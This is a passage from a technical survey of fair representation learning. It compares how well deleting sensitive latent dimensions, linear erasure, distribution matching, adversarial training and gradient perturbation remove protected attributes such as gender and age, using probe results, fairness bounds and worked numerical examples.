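| 71–74 | 208 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.52–0.55 | 0.92 |
| 38–59 | 5,480 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.64 | 0.54–0.57 | 0.92 |
| Under 30 | 908 | 0.65 | 0.53–0.54 | 0.47–0.55 | 0.98 |

In every row, the probe's accuracy was at least 92% on the block that FFVAE is meant to free of age information. Its accuracy never exceeded 66% on an ordinary network with no debiasing.

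The size of FFVAE's code cannot fully explain why it leaked more. The code had 60 dimensions on this data set, compared with eight for LAFTR and 16 for the ordinary network, but CFair also had 60 and leaked far less.

A more likely reason is that FFVAE, unlike the other models, has to reconstruct its input. Adult's 112 input features include age itself. The ordinary network can discard information that does not help predict income, but FFVAE's decoder needs a person's actual age. The sensitive dimension is trained only to indicate whether that age falls in the chosen range, so training encourages the rest of the code to record the age more precisely. A code that gives someone's age as 34 also reveals that they are between 32 and 35. FFVAE's independence penalty should discourage this, but evidently it was not strong enough here.

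The low scores for the other methods are weaker evidence than they look. Only 10% of the people in the training data were aged 32–35, and only 1% were aged 71–74. A probe trained on such data learns to predict "outside the range" almost every time, which scores about 0.50 on a balanced test set. That would explain why the probe did so badly on the ordinary network for these two ranges, though nothing had been done to hide age. The probe was also small, with two hidden layers of 32 units each. LAFTR's score of 0.52 for these ranges is therefore weak evidence that adversarial training removed age from the code.

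The smallest test set has 208 people, so the 95% margin of error is about four points for a score of 0.92 and seven points for a score near 0.50. FFVAE's result is still clearly above chance, but the difference between 0.52 and 0.55 among the other methods could be sampling error.

The results from Reddy and colleagues are also hard to interpret because they averaged each measure over three random seeds and then reported its best value across all the settings they tried. The accuracy, fairness and leakage in one row may therefore come from three different models. They also do not make clear whether the "best" probe accuracy is the lowest or the highest. If it is the lowest, every FFVAE setting leaked at least this much, but if it is the highest, some settings may have leaked less.

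The settings may also have put FFVAE at a disadvantage. Reddy and colleagues tried α values of 10, 100 and 1,000, and γ values of 10, 50 and 100. Creager and colleagues had found that on dSprites, raising γ helped only when α was at least 300. α was therefore probably too low in two-thirds of the combinations Reddy and colleagues tried.

Combining FFVAE with the adversarial methods did little to reduce the leakage. Reddy and colleagues added LAFTR's penalty to FFVAE's non-sensitive block and still obtained probe accuracies of 0.92 to 0.98. With CFair's penalty, the accuracy stayed at 0.92 or above except for ages 71–74, where it fell to 0.79.

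### Background color and box position in images of digits

Reddy and colleagues also made CI-MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits. The task is to tell even numbers from odd ones. Each image has a red or blue background and a small gray box at the top left or top right, and either the background color or the box position can serve as the protected attribute. Every model had a 16-dimensional code, so code size can't explain differences between their results.

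When the background color was protected, the probe could recover it almost completely from many of the debiased codes. The probe scored 1.00 for FFVAE and CFair in every setting. For LAFTR, scores ranged from 0.67 to 1.00 and were lowest when blue backgrounds were extremely rare in training, which again makes the probe's task harder.

The box is a harder test of the methods because it takes up very little of the image. The table shows how well the probe predicted the box's position, which is unrelated to the target in the top row and increasingly correlated with it in the lower rows.

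| Box at left, even / odd digits | Ordinary fully connected network | Ordinary convolutional network | CFair | LAFTR (4 versions) | FFVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.74–1.00 | 1.00 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.61–0.95 | 1.00 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.72–0.97 | 1.00 |

Probes recovered the position perfectly from FFVAE's remaining dimensions in all three cases. The explanation suggested for age does not fully account for this, because the decoder needs only a single yes/no value to place the box. The sensitive dimension could have supplied that value alone, but training left a copy of the information in the remaining dimensions.

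The ordinary networks leaked least when the box was irrelevant to the task, presumably because encoding it didn't help them perform the task. As the correlation grew, the box became useful for telling even from odd, and the leakage rose. Reddy and colleagues found many cases in which a debiased model's code held more information about the protected attribute than the code of a model with no debiasing. They conclude that separating the code into sensitive and non-sensitive parts removed information less successfully than the adversarial methods did.

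These findings do not directly contradict Creager and colleagues' audit, which showed that a larger α reduced leakage on DSpritesUnfair, but not that it eliminated it. However, they suggest that FFVAE's success with synthetic shapes may not carry over to other data, even simple data.

### Stronger probes and conflicting results

In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) searched over many kinds of probes to avoid relying on a single weak one. They used AutoML, software that automatically tries different models and settings and keeps the best. They tested eight debiasing methods on six data sets, which took about 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 AutoML fits.

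One of the eight methods closely resembles the deletion baseline. It uses an invertible neural network to concentrate information about the protected attribute in one latent dimension, sets that dimension to zero, and passes the result through a second invertible network. AutoML could still predict the attribute well above chance on all six data sets.

The other methods without random noise or coarse rounding in their codes also leaked information about the attribute. Cerrato and colleagues relate this to a theorem that a network cannot lose any information about the attribute if every layer is deterministic and one-to-one, because an observer could in principle reverse each layer and recover the input. Deleting a dimension is not one-to-one, since two people who differ only in that dimension get the same code. But in high-dimensional data few people differ in only one dimension, so the deletion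 may give very few people the same code.

For methods that add noise or round their codes coarsely, including Louizos and colleagues' Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE), AutoML's scores approached chance as the penalty on leakage increased. But in an earlier test, reported in *A Variational Approach to Privacy and Fairness* (2020), a random forest predicted the protected attribute in the Adult dataset from the codes of VFAE and a similar model with an accuracy of 0.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.67 for guessing.

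Different penalty strengths could account for the disagreement, since Cerrato and colleagues found that probe accuracy on VFAE approached chance only at the stronger settings. A low score may also come from a code that has become hard to use for any purpose. *Fair Interpretable Representation Learning with Correction Vectors* reports that VFAE lowered the accuracy of outside classifiers below that of always guessing the larger group. A probe score for VFAE or FFVAE therefore applies only to one trained model and its settings, and an engineer who changes either has to run the probe again.

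Nonlinear probes sometimes fail after debiasing. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a test on codes of chest X-rays from the CheXpert data set. Before debiasing, a small neural network predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.89, and a linear probe did so with an AUC of 0.83. After a learned transformation of the whole code, the AUCs fell to 0.52 and 0.50. Because the transformation did not delete selected dimensions, the result does not show that deleting them would work. A larger probe might also have found something that these two missed.

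## From leftover information to unfair decisions

A probe that can still predict gender after the deletion shows how much a bank's decisions could differ between women and men, because any information that identifies a person's gender could also determine whether that person gets a loan. It does not prove that the decisions will differ.

### The largest possible gap

A probe is itself a classifier, so a bank could base its decisions on one. Suppose a probe is right about 73% of the women and 73% of the men. If the bank approves everyone the probe labels a woman, it approves 73% of the women and 27% of the men, and the demographic parity distance is 0.46. For any probe with balanced accuracy B,

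P(probe answers "woman" | woman) − P(probe answers "woman" | man) = 2B − 1

because the second probability is one minus the accuracy on men, and the two accuracies add up to 2B. A probe that is right about 80% of the women and 66% of the men also gives 0.46. The formula does not apply exactly to the 0.736 that Zhang and colleagues measured on CelebA after deletion, since that is an ordinary accuracy and the two groups differ in size.

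*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), which introduced LAFTR, shows that the argument also works in reverse. If a classifier approves women more often than men, with a distance of D, then guessing "woman" for everyone it approves and "man" for everyone else has a balanced accuracy of (1 + D)/2. No classifier can therefore have a distance above 2B* − 1, where B* is the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe.

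This maximum is called the total variation distance between the women's codes and the men's codes:

TV = max over S of | P(r ∈ S | woman) − P(r ∈ S | man) | = 2B* − 1

Here r is the vector of remaining dimensions and S is any set of codes. A yes/no classifier approves the codes in some set S, so its demographic parity distance is one of the differences in this formula. The largest difference comes from approving exactly the codes that are more common among women than men. In the hair-length example, that means approving everyone with long hair, which gives a distance of 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65, equal to 2 × 0.825 − 1.

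In the ten-dimensional Gaussian example, deleting the first dimension lowered the best probe's accuracy from 80.2% to 72.6%. The largest possible distance therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.45.

With real codes, nobody knows B*. A trained probe with a balanced accuracy of 0.73 establishes that some classifier reaches a distance of 0.46, but a better probe might reach a larger one. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem with an encoder that can output only a limited number of codes. It counts how many people from each group receive each code, and uses the counts to calculate an upper limit on the distance that, with 95% confidence, holds for every classifier.

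### Why a classifier may stay below the limit

A classifier reaches the limit only if it separates women from men as well as the code allows. A bank normally trains its classifier to predict loan defaults instead. Madras and colleagues call a user like the bank indifferent, and a user who sets out to discriminate adversarial. An indifferent user's decisions can never be more unfair than an adversarial user's, and may be much fairer.

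How far the distance falls below its maximum depends on which parts of the code the classifier uses. In the Gaussian example, the women's mean is 0.4 higher than the men's in each of the nine remaining dimensions. A classifier that adds up all nine and approves the top half of applicants has a distance of 0.45, the maximum. If it uses only one of the nine, the distance is 0.16. If it subtracts one dimension from another, the two gaps cancel and the distance is zero, although the code still contains as much information about gender as before.

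The distance also depends on the approval rate. If the classifier that adds up all nine dimensions approves only the top 5% of applicants, it approves 9.4% of the women and 0.6% of the men. The distance is just 0.09, even though a woman is about 16 times as likely as a man to get a loan.

Jovanović and colleagues compared the limit with actual classifiers on a health data set in which age was the protected attribute. For one encoder, the limit was 0.391 and the downstream classifier's distance was 0.262. They then trained 24 more classifiers on the same codes, half to be accurate and half to be as unfair as possible. All 24 stayed below the limit, but some of the accurate ones were less fair than the original classifier. Another classifier trained on the same codes can therefore be less fair than the one measured, even when nobody intends to discriminate.

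The gap between limit and outcome can be much wider. Jovanović and colleagues used their codes for five other prediction tasks and kept the distance at or below 0.20, while the limits ranged from 0.48 to 0.73. Part of that gap is an allowance for sampling error, so the true maximum may be lower than these limits.

Deleting a dimension can never raise the limit on unfairness, because every classifier that uses the remaining dimensions could also have been built on the full code. But deletion can make an accurate classifier less fair. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves both statements for equalized odds, and the second holds even for some features unrelated to the protected attribute.

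The same can happen with demographic parity. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply for loans, and half of each group would repay. One dimension of the code is a test score that is biased against women by one point:

| | Would repay | Would default |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2 | 1 |
| Women | 1 | 0 |

Another dimension encodes gender. With both dimensions, a classifier can correct for the bias and make no mistakes. It approves half of the men and half of the women, so its distance is zero. Once the engineer deletes the gender dimension, a score of 1 could belong to any of 30 men who would default or 20 women who would repay, so the most accurate rule is to reject everyone with that score. The bank then approves 30 men and no women. Deletion halves the largest possible distance, from 1 to 0.5, but raises the actual distance from 0 to 0.5.

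### Unfairness when nothing is deleted

In *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello and colleagues tested whether a classifier is fair whenever its target is unrelated to the protected attribute. They used the 12,600 models from their earlier study of disentanglement, which used seven data sets of images in which factors such as shape and color vary independently. For each model and each pair of factors, they trained a classifier on 10,000 labeled examples, with one factor as the target and the other as the protected attribute. They trained more than 90,000 classifiers in total.

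They measured unfairness as

average over groups s of TV( p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s) )

which compares the predictions for each group with the predictions for everyone. For yes/no predictions and two groups of equal size, this is half the demographic parity distance. The researchers averaged it over all the tasks for each model. On five of the seven data sets, the least fair models scored between 15% and 25%. A perfect classifier would have scored zero on every task because the factors were independent.

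This happens partly because the input itself may mix the target with the protected attribute. By Theorem 1 of the study, even a classifier that outputs exactly the right probabilities, p(ŷ|x) = p(y|x), may then violate demographic parity. The proof is a counterexample with input x = min(y, s), where the target y and the attribute s are independent binary variables (0 or 1).

Suppose a camera registers men's smiles but not women's. Half of all people are men, and half of each gender smile. If the camera registers a smile, the person is certainly smiling. If it doesn't, the probability that they are smiling is 1/3, because the person is equally likely to be a smiling woman, a serious woman or a serious man. A classifier that predicts "smiling" with these probabilities does so for 2/3 of the men and 1/3 of the women. The input is a single number, so there is no separate gender dimension to delete.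 Locatello and colleagues warn against reading too much into this worst case, because there may be no code that allows both good and fair predictions in it, and real data may be less extreme.

The other part of the explanation is that a trained classifier may fail to separate two factors that the encoder has mixed, even if the code contains enough information to do so.

Codes with better disentanglement were usually fairer. Five of the six disentanglement scores correlated with lower unfairness on every data set. The strongest correlation was with DCI Disentanglement, which is high when each latent dimension helps predict only one factor. Accuracy could explain part of this, since disentangled codes also made the targets easier to predict. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared each model with the five closest to it in accuracy. The correlations weakened but mostly remained, except for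 several scores on two of the data sets.

Accuracy was itself a useful guide to fairness. Among models trained on the same data with the same seed, the most accurate classifier was fairer than a randomly chosen one 84.2% of the time. This relationship probably depends on the target and the protected attribute being independent, because a perfectly accurate classifier violates demographic parity when they are correlated. Träuble and colleagues found that unfairness scores for a pair of factors rose substantially as the factors became more correlated in the training data.

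Locatello and colleagues' figure of 15–25% is for classifiers that use the whole code. They did not delete any dimensions, so the figure does not measure how well the deletion baseline works. The link with disentanglement gives some reason to expect deletion to work better on disentangled codes, but they did not test this. They also note that the correlations depend on which models they included.

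### Equal decisions from a leaking code

A classifier can make nearly equal decisions across groups even when the code it uses reveals the protected attribute almost completely. Reddy and colleagues found that a probe could predict from FFVAE's remaining dimensions, with 93% accuracy, whether someone was aged 25–43. Yet the rates at which a downstream classifier predicted a high income for people inside and outside that age range differed by only 0.06. The probe's accuracy shows that a difference of 0.86, known as the demographic parity distance, was possible. For ages 38–59, the probe's accuracy was 92% and the distance was 0.01.

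The second result is less impressive than it looks, because FFVAE's best accuracy at predicting income in that test was 59%, and guessing would score 50%. A classifier that gives almost everyone the same answer has a small distance regardless of what its code contains.

FFVAE's results on Reddy and colleagues' images of even and odd digits make the point more clearly, with background color as the protected attribute. Only the correlation between color and target in the training data changed, while the test images were always balanced:

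| Blue background in training, even / odd digits | Probe accuracy | Task accuracy | Demographic parity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| 10% / 90% | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| 1% / 99% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.97 |

The leakage was the same in all three cases, but the distance rose from almost zero to almost one. In the first case, color did not help the classifier predict the label. In the last, color predicted the label correctly for 99% of the training images, so the classifier learned to rely on it. Reddy and colleagues report the best value of each measure, so even the fairest setting had a distance of 0.97 in that case.

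The measure that matters depends on who will use the code. If a bank has one classifier for one task and a stable population of applicants, it can measure the distance directly, and information that the classifier ignores does no harm to demographic parity. The bank has to measure again whenever it retrains the classifier, because new training labels may make the leaked information useful for prediction.

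Leakage matters more if the engineer publishes the code or sells it. Madras and colleagues describe a data owner who sells codes to companies without knowing what the companies will predict. The owner cannot measure the distance of classifiers that do not exist yet, but low leakage would limit the distance of any classifier built from the codes, even one designed to discriminate. *Fair Representation* (2021) also proves guarantees for codes whose users may be adversarial. It leaves open whether an owner could guarantee more if every user cared only about accuracy.

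Even a code with no leakage offers this protection only for the population in which the owner measured it. Lechner and colleagues prove that no code can guarantee demographic parity in every population unless it is the same for everyone. Suppose a rule approves some men and some women and rejects others in both groups. If the only men who apply at a branch are ones it approves, and the only women are ones it rejects, the distance is 1. Real branches will rarely be so extreme, but Lechner and colleagues note that the mix of loan applicants varies with the branch, date and amount requested.

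### What deletion costs in accuracy

If a sensitive dimension also holds information about the target, deleting it makes the downstream classifier less accurate. In the earlier code, which mixes age and lighting by a 45-degree rotation, a classifier with both dimensions can recover the lighting exactly, so it can always predict whether the lighting is brighter than average. After the engineer deletes the first dimension, the classifier's accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A probe for age is also 75% accurate after the deletion, which has removed only half of the probe's advantage over guessing.

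Zhang and colleagues tested whether deleting dimensions reduces accuracy on CelebA, using a task with little unfairness to correct. The task was to predict the label "Oval Face", with gender as the protected attribute. A perfect classifier would have a demographic parity distance of only 0.094, so debiasing should require little loss of accuracy. FFVAE and FD-VAE, which delete dimensions, were slightly less accurate than Zhang and colleagues' own method, which adjusts the code during training but keeps every dimension. The researchers attribute the difference to information lost with the deleted dimensions.

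That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of deletion. The three methods use different encoders, and FFVAE and FD-VAE train theirs with extra objectives that could also reduce accuracy. A cleaner test would compare classifiers trained on the same encoder's codes with and without the sensitive dimensions.

### The cost of parity itself

Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable even with a perfect code. Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that if a classifier satisfies demographic parity exactly, the error rates for the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive.

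Write p₁ and p₂ for the base rates, q₁ and q₂ for the rates of positive predictions, and e₁ and e₂ for the error rates. The proof has three steps:

1. Each mistake changes the number of positives in a group by one, so the error rate is at least the difference between the true and predicted rates: e₁ ≥ |p₁ − q₁| and e₂ ≥ |p₂ − q₂|.
2. Under exact parity, q₁ and q₂ have the same value q, so e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − q| + |q − p₂|.
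3. Going from p₁ to p₂ by way of q cannot be shorter than going directly, so e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂|.

In the earlier example of the two banks, 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would repay, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.20. A bank can reach exactly 0.20 by approving 50 of the men who would repay, all 40 of the women who would repay, and 10 women who would not. It then makes ten mistakes in each group.

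For the label "Attractive" in CelebA, Zhang and colleagues put the difference in base rates between women and men at 0.398. Under exact parity, at least one group must therefore have an error rate of 19.9% or more. Since women make up about 58% of the photographs, the overall error rate is lowest, at about 17%, when all the mistakes concern men. The same calculation gives only about 4% for "Oval Face".

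These errors are measured against the data set's labels. The "Attractive" label records annotators' opinions, so a prediction that disagrees with it is not necessarily wrong. If the labels are biased, some of the lost accuracy may not have been worth keeping.

The limit becomes weaker if the classifier satisfies parity only approximately. With a demographic parity distance of D, the same reasoning gives

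e₁ + e₂ ≥ |p₁ − p₂| − D

For "Attractive", a distance of 0.10 means the error rates add up to at least 0.298. Since D cannot exceed the total variation distance, a code that leaks little imposes a similar limit on every classifier that uses it, even if the classifier's user does not care about parity.

The limit applies to every debiasing method, but it may have little effect on a classifier that already makes many mistakes. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the Adult data set with gender as the protected attribute. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a difference of 0.197. They used adversarial training with penalties of different weights:

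| Weight of the penalty | Overall error | Sum of the two error rates | Lower limit on the sum | Demographic parity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.008 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.084 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.165 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.028 |

Raising the weight to 5 removed most of the distance and added less than one percentage point to the overall error. The sum of the error rates was well above the limit throughout, so the networks could move closer to parity largely by changing which mistakes they made. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added another 3.5 percentage points to the overall error and barely reduced the distance.

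The conflict with accuracy is specific to demographic parity. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019), the paper that introduced CFair, points out that even when the base rates differ, a perfect classifier satisfies accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in both groups. Zhao and Gordon prove that codes with similar distributions in both groups also help achieve accuracy parity if the best decision rule is nearly the same for each group and the labels contain little noise. On Adult, the strongest penalty reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates only from 0.115 to 0.112.

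## Methods that act on the whole code

Deletion works poorly when information about gender is spread over many latent dimensions. Other methods transform the whole code, or change how the downstream classifier learns from it.

### Removing a direction

Linear erasure removes a direction in the latent space, which is a weighted combination of dimensions. In the earlier ten-dimensional Gaussian example, let δ be the vector of differences between the women's means and the men's, and u the vector of length 1 that points the same way. Erasure replaces each code z with

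z′ = z − (u·z)u

The difference between the group means becomes δ − (u·δ)u = 0. Both groups still have the same spread, so their codes now have identical distributions, and no probe can do better than 50%. Deleting the first dimension also removes one direction out of ten, but it leaves the probe's accuracy at 73%.

Erasure also works after the 45-degree rotation that mixed age with lighting. After the rotation, age corresponds to the direction (0.71, 0.71). For the person with the code (1.13, 0.57), u·z is 1.2, and subtracting 1.2 × (0.71, 0.71) leaves (0.28, −0.28). The new code contains no information about age, but a classifier can still recover the lighting exactly. By contrast, deleting one dimension left both the probe for age and the classifier for lighting 75% accurate.

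In practice, an engineer has to estimate δ from labeled examples. In the ten-dimensional example, the typical estimation error with 1,000 people, half of them women, would leave a probe about 54% accurate. With 100 people, the probe would be about 61% accurate.

Two well-known versions choose the directions differently. INLP (iterative nullspace projection, 2020) trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier beats guessing. LEACE (2023) computes the smallest edit, in average squared distance, that makes the group means equal.

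INLP can remove more than necessary. In the earlier example, two dimensions have a within-group correlation of 0.9, and only the first has a gap between women and men. INLP's first round lowers the best probe's accuracy from 68% to 54%, and a second round would remove the only dimension left. Removing the direction of the mean difference deletes the first dimension in one step, and the second contains no information about gender by itself.

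### What linear erasure misses

Equal means give a limited guarantee against linear classifiers trained with a convex loss, such as logistic regression. Such a classifier assigns each person a score w·z + b, so if women and men have the same mean code, they also have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over each group is at least the loss at that average score. Giving everyone the average score therefore works at least as well, so a logistic regression trained to predict gender can do no better with the code than without it.

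Decisions can still differ between the groups. Suppose one dimension is 1 for women and −1 for men, and another is 1 for long hair and −1 for short hair. With the hair-length proportions used earlier, the mean differences are 2 and 1.3. Erasure leaves a single number, which apart from its scale is 1.3 × gender − 2 × hair length:

| | Long hair | Short hair |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −0.7 | 3.3 |
| Men | −3.3 | 0.7 |

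The average is 0.1 for both women and men. But all four values are different, so a nonlinear probe can identify everyone's gender. Deleting the gender dimension would have limited the probe to 82.5% accuracy, so erasure can be worse than deletion. Even a linear rule can be unfair here, since a bank that approves everyone with a negative number approves 80% of the women and 15% of the men.

Erasure does not change the XOR code, in which z₂ and z₃ have the same sign for women and opposite signs for men. Both groups already have a mean of zero in both dimensions, so there is no difference in means to remove, and a small neural network still predicts gender perfectly.

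Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi make the same criticism of INLP and earlier projection methods in *Learning Fair Representations via Rate-Distortion Maximization*. Their alternative, FaRM, trains a neural network to transform the codes so that they are as varied as possible within each gender, which makes the groups overlap. On text, nonlinear probes recovered significantly less about the protected attribute from FaRM's codes than from those produced by earlier methods.

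FaRM would break up the XOR pair, because the women's codes all lie on one line and the men's on another. However, its objective depends only on products of pairs of dimensions. If three dimensions are each 1 or −1 and their product is 1 for women and −1 for men, each group is already as varied as possible by this measure. Changing the code would then not improve FaRM's objective, even though the code determines gender completely.

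### Matching the groups' distributions

A penalty during training can compare more than the means. Louizos and colleagues designed the Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) to produce codes with the same distribution in every group. They give the protected attribute a to the decoder as a separate input, so that the code doesn't need to contain it. The basic version maximizes

E[log p(x|z,a)] − KL( q(z|x,a) ‖ p(z) )

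Information about the attribute can still leak into the code, so they add a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy:

‖ average of ψ(z) over women − average of ψ(z) over men ‖²

If ψ(z) = z, the penalty compares only the means, like linear erasure. Louizos and colleagues instead use a long list of nonlinear features that approximates a Gaussian kernel, k(z, z′) = exp(−γ‖z − z′‖²), which measures how similar two codes are. The penalty is the average similarity among women's codes, plus the average among men's codes, minus twice the average between women's and men's codes. With the exact kernel and unlimited data, the penalty is zero only if women's and men's codes have the same distribution.

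This penalty detects the XOR code. With γ = 0.25, the average similarity of z₂ and z₃ is 0.57 within each group and 0.37 between the groups, so the penalty is 0.57 + 0.57 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.40.

If the attribute correlates with the prediction target, removing the attribute from the code can also remove information about the target. The full model therefore also trains the code to predict target labels.

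VFAE removed much of the information about the protected attribute, but not all of it. On a data set of 147,473 patients, with age as the protected attribute, a linear probe could not predict age from VFAE's codes better than chance, but a random forest could. On photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the lighting fell from 96% to 57%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing if the directions were equally common. Accuracy at recognizing the person rose from 78% to 85%, because lighting was irrelevant to that task. Louizos and colleagues made their predictions from sampled codes because the noise helped to hide the attribute, so averaging many samples might reveal more about it.

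Researchers still use the penalty. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, added it to a VAE with a single latent dimension, which was meant to represent a student's ability or a similar hidden quality. Deletion is useless for such a code, since it would leave nothing. The table shows how a predictor that used only this dimension performed, relative to a model with no fairness constraint:

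| Data set | Penalty | Prediction error | Difference between groups' predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law school grades | No | 1.003 | 0.687 |
| Law school grades | Yes | 1.038 | 0.009 |
| Neighborhood crime | No | 1.344 | 0.348 |
| Neighborhood crime | Yes | 1.632 | 0.001 |

The last column compares the groups' whole distributions of predictions, so it is stricter than comparing averages. The penalty removed nearly all of the difference on both data sets. The error rose by 3% for law school grades, but by 21% for crime.

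Matching distributions requires attribute labels while the encoder is being trained, and protecting a new attribute means training the encoder again. The result also depends on the weight of the penalty, as the VFAE probes described earlier showed.

### Correcting the dimensions that deletion keeps

In *Nearest-Neighbor Density Estimation for Dependency Suppression*, Anderson and Martinetz (2026) delete one latent dimension and correct all the others. They train a VAE whose first latent dimension has a prior mean of 1 for one group and −1 for the other, which encourages the encoder to put the attribute there. They then remove that dimension and pass each remaining one through its own small network, trained to give that dimension the same distribution in both groups.

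The method uses the distance from a value to its neighbors to measure how common that value is. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of women and men, and for one woman's value, the tenth-nearest woman is 0.10 away and the twentieth-nearest person of either gender is 0.15 away. Women are then about 1.5 times as common around that value as in the data overall. The training penalty is the average logarithm of such ratios.

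Because they also report results without the correction, their experiments show how much it adds to deletion. The figures are accuracies in percent, and guessing the protected attribute would score 50:

| Data set | Predicted attribute | Original | Deletion only | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Background shape (protected) | 100 | 55.1 | 51.8 |
| Handwritten digits | Digit | 99.7 | 97.0 | 96.8 |
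| FFHQ portraits | Gender (protected) | 86.2 | 80.4 | 58.2 |
| FFHQ portraits | Smile | 87.9 | 85.4 | 74.8 |
| Chest X-rays | Support devices, such as pacemakers (protected) | 67.4 | 67.1 | 66.1 |
| Chest X-rays | Medical findings | 74.4 | 74.0 | 74.0 |

Deletion was nearly enough for the artificial background shapes. On portraits it removed only 16% of the probe's advantage over guessing, even though the VAE was trained with gender labels. The correction removed 77%, but accuracy for smiles was about 11 points lower than with deletion alone. On X-rays neither step made much difference.

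The correction treats each dimension separately, so it would leave an XOR pair unchanged. Anderson and Martinetz first tried a single network for all the dimensions, but it tended to move information about the attribute from the first dimension back into the others.

### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the encoder competes with a classifier, the adversary, that tries to predict the protected attribute from the code. The adversary minimizes its own loss, while the encoder and the downstream classifier minimize

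target loss − λ · adversary's loss

A larger λ gives more weight to hiding the attribute. If the adversary were always the best possible classifier, reducing it to guessing would mean the code contained no information about the attribute. But a real adversary is a particular network with limited training, and as Anderson and Martinetz point out, a stronger or better-suited one may still recover the attribute later. With the XOR code, a linear adversary would do no better than guessing, so it would give the encoder no training signal to remove the attribute.

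Adversarial methods are also difficult to train, according to Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi. But they can preserve useful information well. In Anderson and Martinetz's comparison on portraits, an adversarial method left gender predictable with 65.5% accuracy, higher than with their own method, but smiles could still be predicted with 86.6% accuracy. The adversarial method had an advantage because its encoder was trained with smile labels.

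Deleting the sensitive block can be combined with training an adversary against the remaining dimensions. Reddy and colleagues found that this usually removed little of the information about age on the Adult data set. CFair's adversaries need target labels, so using them also means training a new encoder for each new prediction task, which loses some of FFVAE's flexibility.

Park and colleagues had more success with the opposing classifiers they added to FFVAE, but they measured decisions rather than leakage. The two results are compatible with Reddy and colleagues' general conclusion from their benchmark that debiasing methods reduce bias through loss functions that balance the groups, and do not completely remove the sensitive information from the code. Reddy and colleagues also found that some models' results varied greatly with the random seed, so one good training run is weak evidence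 that a method works.

### Perturbing every dimension

Zhang and colleagues propose DVGE, short for "debiasing via gradient-based explanation", as an alternative to deletion that keeps every dimension. It has four steps:

1. Train a VAE and freeze it.
2. Train an attribute classifier d to predict gender from the full code.
3. Train the downstream classifier g on perturbed codes.
4. For new people, give g the ordinary, unperturbed code.

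The perturbed code is

z′ = z + Clip_ε( η₁∇d(z) − η₂∇g(z) )

The signs make sense if ∇d(z) and ∇g(z) are the gradients of the two classifiers' losses. A gradient gives the effect on the loss of a small increase in each dimension. Adding ∇d(z) makes gender harder to predict, and subtracting ∇g(z) makes the target easier to predict. The weights η₁ and η₂ control the strength of each effect. If the attribute classifier relies on a proxy such as hair length, the perturbation also acts on that proxy.

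Clip_ε limits how far each dimension can move. On CelebA, the limit was 10% of the dimension's value. Suppose a dimension has the value 0.50, its gradients are −0.3 for gender and 0.1 for the target, and both weights are 0.5. The formula gives a change of −0.20, but the limit is 0.05, so the new value is 0.45. With this limit, no dimension can change sign, so DVGE could not hide gender in an XOR code.

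To test how much the perturbation hides, Zhang and colleagues set η₂ to zero and trained new probes on the perturbed CelebA codes. The table gives the highest accuracy that the probes reached for gender:

| Encoder | Unperturbed | η₁ = 0.1 | η₁ = 0.2 | η₁ = 0.5 | η₁ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.798 | 0.767 | 0.735 | 0.675 | 0.648 |
| Ordinary VAE | 0.804 | 0.769 | 0.733 | 0.686 | 0.668 |

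At η₁ = 0.2, the perturbation already hid gender about as well as deletion did. At the strongest setting, the probe's accuracy for the FactorVAE was 0.648, compared with 0.736 after deletion and about 0.58 for always answering "woman". The perturbation at that setting removed roughly 69% of the probe's advantage over always answering "woman".

But once the downstream classifier is in use, it receives the original codes instead of these perturbed ones. A probe predicts gender from the original codes with an accuracy of 0.798. Zhang and colleagues argue that the classifier relies less on gender because of its training. That may be true of their classifier, but any other classifier could still use the gender information in the codes. DVGE is therefore unsuitable for someone who wants to publish or sell the codes.

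For predicting attractiveness on CelebA, DVGE was almost always more accurate than FFVAE, FD-VAE and adversarial training at the same demographic parity distance, and it worked about as well with an ordinary VAE as with a FactorVAE. When the protected attribute combined gender and age, its accuracy advantage shrank near a distance of zero.

The results were more mixed on South German Credit, a data set of 1,000 loan applicants, with age as the protected attribute. At similar demographic parity distances, DVGE was much more accurate than FFVAE and adversarial training, but only as accurate as FD-VAE or slightly more so. FFVAE and adversarial training achieved smaller equal opportunity gaps than DVGE but were less accurate.

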